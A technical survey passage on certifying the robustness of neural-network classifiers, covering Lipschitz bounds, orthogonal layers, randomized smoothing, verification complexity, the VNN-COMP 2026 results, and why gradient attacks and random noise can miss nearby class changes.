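Brau and colleagues give the formula for any ℓp norm, provided the same norm measures inputs and scores. The divisor is √2·L for ℓ2 and 2L for ℓ∞. Their theorem also includes inputs at exactly the certified distance. The top two scores can tie there, so the theorem needs a rule that ties go to the original class. At any smaller distance, the class stays the same without this rule.

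L must be a Lipschitz constant for the whole score vector. If each score separately has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the gap between two scores can shrink by up to twice the size of the input change, so the divisor is 2 and the radius in the example falls to 0.3.

The formula can also give a smaller certificate than necessary, because it doesn't account for scores that rise and fall together. Leino and colleagues therefore bound the difference between each pair of scores directly. Suppose a classifier has one layer and two scores, with weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The layer's spectral norm is about 1.34, so a margin of 0.6 gives a certificate of 0.6/(√2 × 1.34), or about 0.32. The difference between the scores has weights (0.2, −0.6), with length 0.63. Dividing 0.6 by 0.63 gives a certificate of 0.95, three times as large.

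### Using the slope near the input

A certificate need not use a constant that holds for every possible input. In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko, in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a version that depends only on the slope near x. Choose a radius R, and let K_j be the largest dual norm of ∇F_c − ∇F_j within distance R of x. This is the fastest rate at which the gap between classes c and j can shrink in that region. The class is then guaranteed to stay the same up to a distance of

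min( R, the smallest value of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / K_j over all rivals j ).

R appears in the minimum because K_j is valid only within R. A larger R raises this cap but may include steeper parts of the function, so the theorem uses whichever R gives the largest result.

Suppose there is one rival, the margin is 0.6, and the gap shrinks at a rate of at most 1 within 0.5 of x and at most 3 further out. With R = 0.5, the guarantee is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.6/1, which is 0.5. A bound for the whole input space would have to use the rate of 3 and would give only 0.6/3 = 0.2.

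The theorem gives the exact stable radius for linear scores. In the earlier example, g(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ at (2, 1), it reproduces the radii of 0.4 in ℓ2 and 2/7 in ℓ∞.

Hein and Andriushchenko argue that local bounds suit classifiers especially well because the scores of an ideal robust classifier would be almost flat across large regions and change sharply between them. A global constant depends on the steepest transition, even for inputs far from it. In their experiments with neural networks, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

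This did not always produce strong guarantees. They also tested kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, on MNIST digits. The average guaranteed radius was between 0.037 and 0.058 in ℓ2, depending on the training method, but their attack needed an average change of between 1.91 and 3.12 to alter the class. The true average of the smallest change that alters the class lies between the guaranteed radius and the attack's figure, which differ by a factor of 30 or more. They attribute the weak guarantees mainly to a loose bound on the slope.

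### Why δ and L mean little without the margin

Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the class at any input, because the largest score stays the largest. Multiplying by 10, for example, turns the scores 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 into 10, 4 and 1. The margin rises from 0.6 to 6 and L from 1 to 10, so the certificate remains 0.42. The smallest δ for any given ε also increases tenfold.

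Multiplying by 0.01 instead would give L = 0.01 and a tiny δ, which might make the classifier look very stable. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to judging a classifier by the Lipschitz constant of its scores.

Confidence is misleading for the same reason. After softmax, scores of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 give the top class a probability of 51%. Multiplying all of the classifier's scores by 10 raises that probability to 99.7%, but the distance to the nearest input of another class stays the same.

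Brau and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph from CIFAR-10. A ResNet-56, a standard image network with 56 layers, classifies it with a margin of 10.2, but a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 can reduce this margin to zero. A network built to have L = 1 needs a margin of only 0.34 to certify the same photograph to a radius of about 0.24.

The ResNet's margin is 30 times larger, but it shrinks to zero at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance, so the network's L must be at least 146/√2, or about 103. This single photograph is enough to show that a large margin doesn't guarantee a large stable radius.

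If a network has a finite Lipschitz constant, dividing its scores by that constant gives it L = 1 but shrinks its margins by the same factor. L = 1 is therefore easy to achieve on its own, and the difficult part is to obtain large margins while keeping L small.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Another way to avoid the problem of scale is to ignore the scores and measure each input's distance to the nearest input of another class, called the stable radius. Liu and Hansen define "class stability" as the integral of this distance over the input space. If the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the class switches at 0.5, the class stability is 0.25. Rescaling the scores or renaming the labels does not change the class stability.

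However, their exact definition also treats everything outside the input space as an extra class, which makes it unsuitable for images. If we pick the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-sized image at random between 0 and 1, the value closest to either limit is on average only 0.00016 away from it. So no classifier of such images can have a class stability above 0.00016, not even one that gives every image the same label. Von Berg and colleagues avoid this by considering only permitted inputs and averaging over the distribution of the data.

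Under this definition, class stability is the area under the curve that plots the share of inputs at which the classifier is ε-stable against ε. Because class stability is an average, very different curves can have the same area. If half of the inputs have a stable radius of 1 and the rest have a radius close to 0, class stability is about 0.5. It is also 0.5 if every input has a radius of 0.5. At ε = 0.4, however, the first classifier is stable on half of the inputs and the second on all of them.

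Liu and Hansen prove that for any classification rule on a closed and bounded input space, some neural network differs from the rule on an arbitrarily small volume of inputs and has almost the same class stability. The theorem shows that stable networks exist for these problems but doesn't provide a way to find one. Liu and Hansen caution that in related problems, a suitable network provably exists but no algorithm can compute it beyond a certain accuracy.

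Computing class stability exactly is also impractical for large networks, but certificates give a lower bound and attacks give an upper bound. For two classes, von Berg and colleagues show that the average margin divided by L never exceeds class stability, because each certificate is at most the stable radius.

### Class stability and model size

von Berg and colleagues also relate class stability to the number of parameters in a model, p. Let n be the number of training examples and d the number of values in each input. If a classifier fits noisy training data too well, they prove that its class stability is, with high probability, at most about

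constant × √(p/(nd)),

as long as p is at least n and d is large. If p is close to n, this limit is proportional to 1/√d, which is small for images. To stop the limit from shrinking as d grows, p has to be of the order of n × d.

For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, n × d is about 154 million. The theorem describes how the limit scales, but its constant is unknown, so 154 million is not a threshold that a model has to cross.

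Here, "too well" means that the classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error that any classifier in the family can achieve on new data, so it has memorised noise. The theorem also assumes that every classifier in the family makes some errors on new data, for example because some labels are wrong. If the labels are clean and the classes are far apart, a linear classifier with few parameters can be both accurate and stable, so the paper's subtitle, "Stable Classifiers Need Overparameterization", is too general.

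The proof also requires the data to satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which any Lipschitz function of a random input is usually close to its average. Gaussian data satisfy it, but whether photographs do is an open question. The main theorem covers a finite family of classifiers and uses the logarithm of the family's size in place of p. For networks with continuous parameters, a similar limit applies to the average margin divided by L.

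They trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, then used attacks to estimate the average distance to another class. This distance grew with width before levelling off, as did test accuracy. The results are consistent with the theorem, but an attack can miss the nearest input of another class, so these estimates may be too high. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks also classified only about half of the test images correctly. Networks with certificates would be a better test of whether the trend continues in accurate networks.

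### Building a network with a known Lipschitz constant

If no layer can increase distances, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Making the weights small enough easily achieves this, but it also makes the margins small. The aim is to find layers that shrink distances as little as possible without ever increasing them.

Orthogonal matrices are ideal because they only rotate and reflect vectors, which leaves their lengths unchanged, so one layer cannot shrink what another has to stretch. Designers also tend to replace ReLU, which sends both −1 and −5 to 0 and so destroys the distance between them. A popular alternative, MaxMin, sorts each pair of values by size and never shrinks the gradient passing back through it.

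Ordinary training would quickly make an orthogonal matrix W non-orthogonal. One remedy is to add a penalty for the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which are equal when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues point out that this only brings W close to orthogonal, so it does not guarantee L = 1.

Another method is to train an unrestricted matrix V and calculate W from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

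W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

W reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to that span unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W sends (a, b) to (−b, −a), which has the same length. The network is called BRONet.

Some earlier formulas needed a step-by-step approximation that could fail. Lai and colleagues found that one of them, LOT, produced a non-orthogonal layer when they started training from a common choice of random weights. Such errors invalidate certificates that assume L = 1. If each of 12 layers stretched distances by 1%, L could be as high as 1.13 and the certificates could be 13% too large.

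A third approach changes the training step so that it moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) multiplies W by the exponential of a matrix A that equals minus its own transpose. This exponential is always a rotation, so W stays orthogonal, but it is slow to calculate. Because each step is small, the method usually keeps only the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … For a rotation of 0.03 radians, the first three terms stretch distances by one part in ten million, but 10,000 such steps could add up to 0.1%. The method therefore replaces every matrix with the closest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

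LipNeXt also avoids convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels using a small grid of weights. Hu and colleagues claim that a convolution on a single channel, with opposite edges of the image joined, preserves every distance only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. Their proof has a gap, and the claim is false for very small images. For example, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserve distances on a ring of three pixels. The claim is true when the image is at least about twice as wide as the grid, which is usually the case. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes them with orthogonal matrices.

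### How much these networks can certify

The standard measure is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies to a radius of at least ε. These are the results for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm:

| Network | Parameters | Added generated images | Accuracy | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
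| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt beats a similarly sized BRONet by only 0.6 percentage points at ε = 36/255. Most of its lead comes from its larger versions. Adding generated images to the training data helped BRONet more, by 7.7 points.

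Larger models were not always more stable. When trained without generated images, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt was more accurate than the smaller one but certified fewer images at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. The result qualifies the trend that von Berg's group found, although certificates and attacks measure different things.

ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of larger photographs, is much harder. At ε = 36/255, BRONet reaches a certified robust accuracy of 37.6%, or 40.7% with generated images. LipNeXt reaches 41.2% without generated images, but uses two billion parameters to BRONet's 86 million. For ε = 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, which reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier design, LiResNet. Training for the larger radius lowered LipNeXt's accuracy on unaltered images from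 57.0% to 41.0%.

These figures are not comparable with the 75.28% accuracy under attack in Bunzel's ranking of CIFAR-10 models. That accuracy was measured by running attacks, not proved, and its ℓ∞ neighbourhood with ε = 8/255 extends to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, four times the largest radius in the table. A certificate of 36/255 in ℓ2 covers an equal-sized change to every value only if that change is less than 0.65 of a brightness level.

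The true robust accuracy of these networks may be higher than the figures in the table, because a certificate is only a lower bound on the stable radius. At ε = 36/255, the largest LipNeXt classifies 11% of the test images correctly without certifying them, and some of those predictions are probably stable.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides certificates for any classifier, even one with no known Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original classifier.

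Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing is a Lipschitz method in disguise. Let p_j(x) be the probability that the original classifier assigns class j to x plus noise, where the noise in each value has standard deviation σ. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Then the score

G_j(x) = Φ⁻¹(p_j(x))

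is Lipschitz in ℓ2 with constant 1/σ, no matter how erratic the original classifier is.

To see why, suppose x moves by a distance r. Its noisy copies move with it. This changes the probability of class j most when the class occupies everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. The boundary is then |Φ⁻¹(p_j)| standard deviations from x. The movement is r/σ standard deviations long, so it changes Φ⁻¹(p_j) by r/σ. For a region of any other shape, Φ⁻¹(p_j) changes by at most r/σ.

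Each score has its own bound, so the gap between the top two can shrink by at most 2r/σ. If their probabilities are p_A and p_B, the certified radius is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For σ = 0.25, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.32.

The formula is exact, but we have to estimate its probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, because an unrepresentative sample can make the radius too large. Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 10,000 copies get the same class. Allowing a 0.1% risk of error, we can conclude only that the true probability of that class is at least 99.93%, which gives a radius of 0.80.

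Hu and colleagues consider even this level of risk unacceptable when security is critical, and say that reducing it requires many more copies. But in this example, cutting the risk from one in a thousand to one in a billion requires no extra copies and only lowers the radius from 0.80 to 0.72. Their objection to the amount of computation is stronger. Smoothing typically runs the network thousands or tens of thousands of times per image, so most evaluations cover at most 1,000 test images. A network with a known L needs to run only once per image.

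### Attention has no global bound

Smoothing has an important advantage for transformers, the design used in today's language models and many image models. A transformer divides its input into pieces called tokens and represents each one as a vector. Its attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of pairs of tokens. Brau and colleagues note that these products prevent standard attention from being Lipschitz.

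For example, suppose the tokens are three single numbers, a, s and −s, with a close to 0, and the weight that a gives to each token t is proportional to e^(a·t). When a = 0, the weights are equal and the average is 0. A slight increase in a shifts weight from −s to s, and the average rises at a rate of about (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. The rate grows without limit as s increases, so no single L works for all inputs.

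But pixel values are bounded and attention is smooth, so attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on any ε-neighbourhood. In practice, the difficulty is finding one small enough to be useful. Researchers have designed Lipschitz versions of attention, for example by replacing the dot products with squared distances, but the bound for that version grows with the number of tokens. As of late 2026, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

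### When the certifier is wrong

A correct formula can still give wrong results if the program that applies it contains a mistake. LeanDojo's proofs cover the mathematics of certification, not the programs that carry it out. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three faults in the code that Leino and colleagues released with their method.

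The most serious fault made the program underestimate L when some weights were very small. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged, but it made the program's estimate of L far too low. The program then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58 in ℓ2. Of the 10,000 test images, 8,682 were certified by the program but had adversarial examples within that distance, which the researchers found.

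The program also mishandled ties. If all the scores at an input are equal, the margin is 0 and no positive radius is justified, but the program certified such inputs for every ε. An attacker who knows the network can search for one. The remaining fault came from rounding. With tiny weights, the program could calculate L as exactly 0, which implies that no change to the input can affect the scores.

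The method for calculating L was also unsafe, so fixing these bugs would not have been enough. The program used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and its transpose to find the direction that the matrix stretches most. Its estimates approach the spectral norm from below. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a norm of 2. Starting from (0.1, 1), power iteration gives successive estimates of 1.01, 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98. Stopping at 1.19 would make the certificate 68% too large.

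Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. For the same matrix it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Stopping early therefore overestimates the norm, which makes the certificate too small but still safe. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code, and replaced rounded decimals with exact fractions.

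This made little difference to the results. On the same MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images as stable at ε = 0.3, and the original program certified 95.76%. Attacks showed that the true percentage of stable images could be at most 1.72 percentage points higher than the verified program's figure.

The greater limitation is that the verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The best CIFAR-10 network that Tobler and colleagues trained within these limits had a certified robust accuracy of 35.95% at ε = 0.141, which is about 36/255. LipNeXt reaches 81.7% at that radius, but without a verified program. The proofs also assume some standard mathematical facts and apply to a network that calculates with exact numbers. A network in use rounds its results, and the verified program does not account for all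 the resulting errors.

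## Testing whether a model is stable at an input

Lipschitz certificates work best for networks designed to have a small L. On an ordinary network, the certified radius is often far smaller than the ε we care about, so researchers examine the neighbourhood itself. They can try to prove that no point in N_ε(x) changes the output, run an attack that searches for one that does, or test random points. Any point that changes the output shows that the model is unstable at x. Only a proof can show that it is stable, because an attack or random test can miss such a point.

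Casadio and colleagues define a measure for each method: the share of inputs at which a property provably holds, the share at which a given attack fails to break it, and the average share of random points in the neighbourhood that satisfy it. If a property holds throughout a neighbourhood, no attack or random sample there can violate it, so the provable share never exceeds the other two, but it can be far lower. Under random sampling, their networks scored 100% for ε-δ stability and over 98% for a variant of ε-robustness that requires the probability of the true class to stay above a set threshold. Yet for networks with ordinary training, the verification program Marabou proved ε-δ stability at only 0.5% of the clothing images and none of the traffic signs.

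### Turning the neighbourhood into linear constraints

For a ReLU network and an ℓ∞ neighbourhood, a computer can determine exactly whether the model is stable at an input x. The neighbourhood is a box, with each input value between x_i − ε and x_i + ε. The weighted sums in each layer are linear, so only the ReLUs are nonlinear, and each has two cases. A neuron with input z is on and outputs z if z ≥ 0, or is off and outputs 0 if z ≤ 0.

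Once we pick a case for every neuron, all the conditions are linear, including the condition that another class scores higher than the original one. Linear programming can then quickly find a point that meets them all or show that none exists. The classifier is stable at the input if no combination of cases produces such a point.

As an example, take a network with one input t and two hidden neurons. The gap between its two scores is

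g(t) = 1.5 − ReLU(t + 1) + 0.9 ReLU(t),

and the class is positive when g(t) > 0. At x = 1, g is 0.4. With ε = 3, t can range from −2 to 4, and there are four combinations to check:

| ReLU(t + 1) | ReLU(t) | Range of t | g(t) | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −2 to −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| On | Off | −1 to 0 | 0.5 − t | 0.5 |
| On | On | 0 to 4 | 0.5 − 0.1t | 0.1 |
| Off | On | None | – | – |

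The gap stays positive in every case, so the classifier is ε-stable at x = 1 for ε = 3. The gap first reaches 0 at t = 5, which makes the stable radius 4.

Each neuron has two cases, so k neurons have up to 2^k combinations. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers often use as a test have 300 neurons, and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. In practice, many neurons can't change sign within a small neighbourhood and need only one case, and good solvers rule out large groups of combinations at once.

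### How hard an exact answer can be

Wurm proves that three checks are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ norm: whether the network assigns a specified class to every point of the neighbourhood, whether its scores are ε-δ stable, and whether they satisfy a pointwise Lipschitz bound. The first check tests ε-stability if the specified class is the one predicted at x, and ε-robustness if it is the true label.

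A problem belongs to co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For stability, the "no" answer is that the network is unstable, and the proof consists of the case for each neuron and the rival class that wins. Solving one linear program confirms that some point in the neighbourhood fits both. Nobody knows how to give every stable network a comparably short proof of stability.

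"Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. The proof uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with a list of clauses, each containing three conditions such as "a is true" or "b is false". The question is whether some choice of true and false values meets at least one condition in every clause.

In a slightly simplified version of Wurm's construction, each variable has one input value between 0 and 1, and x is the centre of this box, where every value is 0.5. A value above 0.5 supports "true" and a value below 0.5 supports "false", with a strength of twice its distance from 0.5. Each clause's score is the strength of its best-supported condition, and the network outputs the sum of the scores of all n clauses.

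At the centre the total is 0. If the puzzle has a solution, the total reaches n at a corner of the box, which is 0.5 away. If it has no solution, at least one clause always receives 0, so the total never exceeds n − 1. The network is therefore ε-δ stable at the centre, with ε = 0.5 and δ = n − 0.5, exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Adding a second score that always equals n − 0.5 turns the network into a classifier, which is ε-stable at the centre under exactly the same condition.

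The construction also covers the pointwise Lipschitz bound with L = 2n − 1, but Wurm's version has a gap. It adds the three strengths in a clause and caps the sum at 1, so a clause with three supported conditions reaches 1 after a third of the distance. A puzzle with three variables and all eight possible clauses has no solution, but the total can still reach 4 at a distance of 1/6, which violates the bound of 2.5 there. Using the largest strength instead of the capped sum repairs the proof, and a few extra ReLUs can compute the maximum.

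Unless P = NP, no method can carry out these checks on every network in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. This does not prove that the time must grow exponentially, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check than the hardest possible ones.

In the ℓ2 norm, the neighbourhood is a ball, which linear constraints cannot describe exactly. Wurm's suggestion that such norms probably make the problem much harder looks too pessimistic for classifiers and ℓ2. Once every neuron has a case, convex quadratic programming can efficiently find the point of a flat-sided region that is closest to x.

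### Checking ε-δ stability with a program for classes

Wurm shows that a program that can only check whether a class changes can also check ε-δ stability, using a new network that joins two copies of the original. One copy always receives x, and the other receives the variable input x′. For each of the m outputs, the new network subtracts each copy's value from the other's, giving 2m differences. The largest difference is the change in the output measured in ℓ∞. The new network also has one more output, which always equals δ.

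If we treat these 2m + 1 outputs as scores, the class at x is "δ", because all the differences there are 0. The class stays "δ" throughout the neighbourhood exactly when no output changes by more than δ, provided ties go to "δ".

For the earlier function g(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ at (2, 1), the three scores are g(x′) − 2, 2 − g(x′) and δ. Within an ℓ∞ distance of ε = 0.1, g changes by at most 0.7. If δ = 0.8, the third score is always the largest, so g is ε-δ stable at (2, 1). If δ = 0.6, the scores at (2.1, 0.9) are 0.7, −0.7 and 0.6, so the class changes and g is not ε-δ stable at (2, 1).

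The translation also works in the opposite direction. If c is the class at x, the sum of ReLU(F_j − F_c) over all other classes j is 0 at x and positive wherever another class scores higher than c. If ties go to c, the class is therefore stable exactly when this sum is ε-δ stable with δ = 0.

### Faster bounds that may answer "unknown"

A program can calculate a range that must contain the output without checking each combination of cases. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each neuron separately. In the example with one input, ReLU(t + 1) lies between 0 and 5, and ReLU(t) lies between 0 and 4, so the gap g is at least 1.5 − 5 + 0 = −3.5. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it combines two extremes that cannot occur at the same t.

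Linear bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. As t goes from −2 to 4, ReLU(t + 1) never rises above the straight line 5(t + 2)/6, and ReLU(t) never falls below 0 or below t. Substituting these bounds gives

g(t) ≥ 1.5 − 5(t + 2)/6 + 0.9 max(0, t).

The right-hand side is lowest at t = 0, where it is about −0.17. This bound is much closer than −3.5 to the true minimum of 0.1, but it is still negative, so it does not prove stability.

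Both bounds are sound, because the true output never falls outside the calculated range. If the range excludes a change of class, the classifier is stable. Otherwise, the program has to return "unknown", since the change may exist only in the relaxed version of the network.

Splitting the problem can resolve such cases. For t between −2 and 0, ReLU(t) is 0 and ReLU(t + 1) never exceeds (t + 2)/2, so g is at least 0.5. For t between 0 and 4, both neurons are on and g = 0.5 − 0.1t, which is at least 0.1. Together, these bounds prove stability. This method, called branch and bound, keeps splitting the parts where the bounds are inconclusive. Given enough time, it can reach the exact answer for a ReLU network.

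### What verification programs can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs. The main track had 3,373 problems, involving systems such as image classifiers, flight controllers and power grids. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved.

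Image classifiers were among the harder problems. These are α,β-CROWN's results on five sets of them:

| Images and networks | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, a residual network with 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
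| CIFAR-10, two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, six networks trained to allow certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The difficulty depends on more than the size of the network. VGG-16 is by far the largest, but some of its 18 problems let only a single pixel change. The transformers are tiny and their ε is only 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN left over a third of their problems unsolved. The CIFAR-100 set also excludes images that basic linear bounds could already verify, so 127 out of 200 understates how well the program does on typical images.

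SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much relaxed bounds can prove without any splitting. It runs an attack, then tries linear bounds, and answers "unknown" if neither settles the problem. It produced 120 proofs on 150 malware-classification problems, one fewer than α,β-CROWN, but none on the CIFAR-100 set, partly because of how the designers chose the images. Across the 17 of 24 benchmarks it entered, it found 544 proofs.

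Unsolved cases leave a network's robust accuracy uncertain. Before the competition, the designer of the last set in the table ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified a robust accuracy of 60.28% and timed out on 14.33% of the images, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. For a smaller network at ε = 8/255, the range was narrower, from 35.49% to 36.83%, but that network classified only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly.

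A verification program can also be wrong. The organisers checked counterexamples by running the network on them, but they had no similar check for proofs. They accepted a proof unless another program found a valid counterexample. One entry, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the designers had already removed every image on which a strong attack succeeded, so a false proof was unlikely to be caught. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, and the next-best program proved only 123 of the transformer problems, so ACT's perfect score needs independent confirmation. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

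### What a failed attack shows

Most attacks on image classifiers are versions of projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts at x or at a random point in its neighbourhood and calculates the gradient of the loss, which measures how badly the network's scores fit a given label. In the ℓ∞ version, it moves every input value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any value that is more than ε from its original value in x, or outside the permitted range, back to the nearest allowed value, and repeats the process.

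A test of ε-robustness uses the true label in the loss, but a test of ε-stability has to use the class the model predicts at x. The difference matters when that prediction is wrong, and standard evaluations never test misclassified images for stability.

PGD can miss a change of class within ε of the input. In the example with one input, take x = −1.5 and ε = 7, so that t ranges from −8.5 to 5.5. The class changes at t = 5, but g is flat at −1.5, so the gradient there is 0 and an attack that starts at x never moves. Biggio and colleagues had the same problem in their early attacks on neural networks.

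Starting gradient descent from several random points makes it more likely to find a change of class. Descent succeeds from any start above t = −1, and these starts make up 46% of the neighbourhood, so ten random starts all fail only about 0.2% of the time. Random sampling without a gradient finds a change of class only when a sample lands between 5 and 5.5, which happens in 3.6% of tries.

AutoAttack, the standard test in the RobustBench ranking, reduces the risk further by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the nearest class boundary, and one uses no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it.

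The result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A stronger attack can lower that bound, as happened with Jin and Rinard's model, whereas a proof gives a lower bound that no attack can reduce.

VNN-COMP included 60 artificial problems to test this weakness, some with counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD for its counterexamples, found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 but gave one incorrect answer. Because the problems are artificial, these results are not evidence that PGD misses as many counterexamples on ordinary networks.

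### Why random noise misses nearby changes

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) define ε-stability as Jin and Rinard do, for two classes and the ℓ2 norm. They compare it with a weaker property, ε-stability at x with confidence υ. A classifier has this property if a change drawn from a chosen probability distribution over changes of size at most ε leaves the class the same with probability at least υ.

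Random samples can establish this weaker property, with a small risk of error. If 2,000 random changes to x all leave the class the same, we can be 95% confident that υ is at least 0.9985. But the remaining 0.15% may include a very small change to x that alters the class.

Suppose that the boundary between the classes is flat near x and lies at a distance r, and draw changes uniformly from the ball of radius R around x, where R is at least r. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

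½ (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of input values. The proof is short. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball, centred on the boundary point nearest to x, with radius √(R² − r²). The volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power n, and comparing the two volumes gives the formula.

In two dimensions, with R = 2r, about 20% of random changes cross the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 and the chance of crossing is below 10⁻¹⁹². Even when R = 10r, the chance is at most about one in ten million. A random change is spread over all 3,072 dimensions, so typically only about 1/55 of its length points towards or away from the boundary, while an attack can point the whole change at the boundary.

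To test this on real networks, Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 and two other datasets into pairs of classes and trained a small network for each pair. They also tested existing networks on ImageNet. For each correctly classified image, they followed the loss gradient in a straight line and recorded the smallest change that altered the class. If this attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random changes to the image, drawn from balls with radii up to ten times the size of that smallest change. The table gives results for test images. Its noise figures show the share of successfully attacked images for which at least one of the 2,000 random changes altered the class.

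| | CIFAR-10 | Clothing | Traffic signs | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken by the attack | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% |
| Noise up to 2 times the attack | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | – |
| Noise up to 5 times the attack | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | – |
| Noise up to 10 times the attack | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% |

The results broadly fit the theory. Noise twice as large as the attack almost never worked, and noise was least effective on ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values. But for CIFAR-10, with noise ten times as large as the attack, the formula predicts almost no successes in 2,000 tries, and there were many. One likely reason is that an attack along a single line does not find the nearest boundary. If the true stable radius were 60% of the attack's size, the noise would be 17 times the stable radius, and about one sample in 2,000 would cross a flat boundary.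 Another possible reason is that real boundaries are curved.

Noise misses the boundary because typical inputs lie some distance from it. Sutton and colleagues study two artificial classes, each filling half of a ball, with the flat sides facing each other. When the dimension n is high, most points lie very close to the flat side of their half. If the flat sides touch, the tiny part of the noise that points across the boundary is often enough to change the class, however large n becomes. If a fixed gap separates them, the chance of a change falls exponentially as n grows, because this part of the noise shrinks while the gap stays the same. Noise can therefore fail to reveal instability just beyond a small stable radius.

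Adding noise during training did not solve the problem either. On CIFAR-10, it greatly reduced accuracy without making the networks much harder to attack.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that methods using random noise to certify a classifier need a number of samples that grows exponentially with n. This is true of methods that rely on finding a counterexample by chance, but not of randomized smoothing, which certifies the majority vote over noisy copies of the input without having to find the original classifier's nearest boundary.

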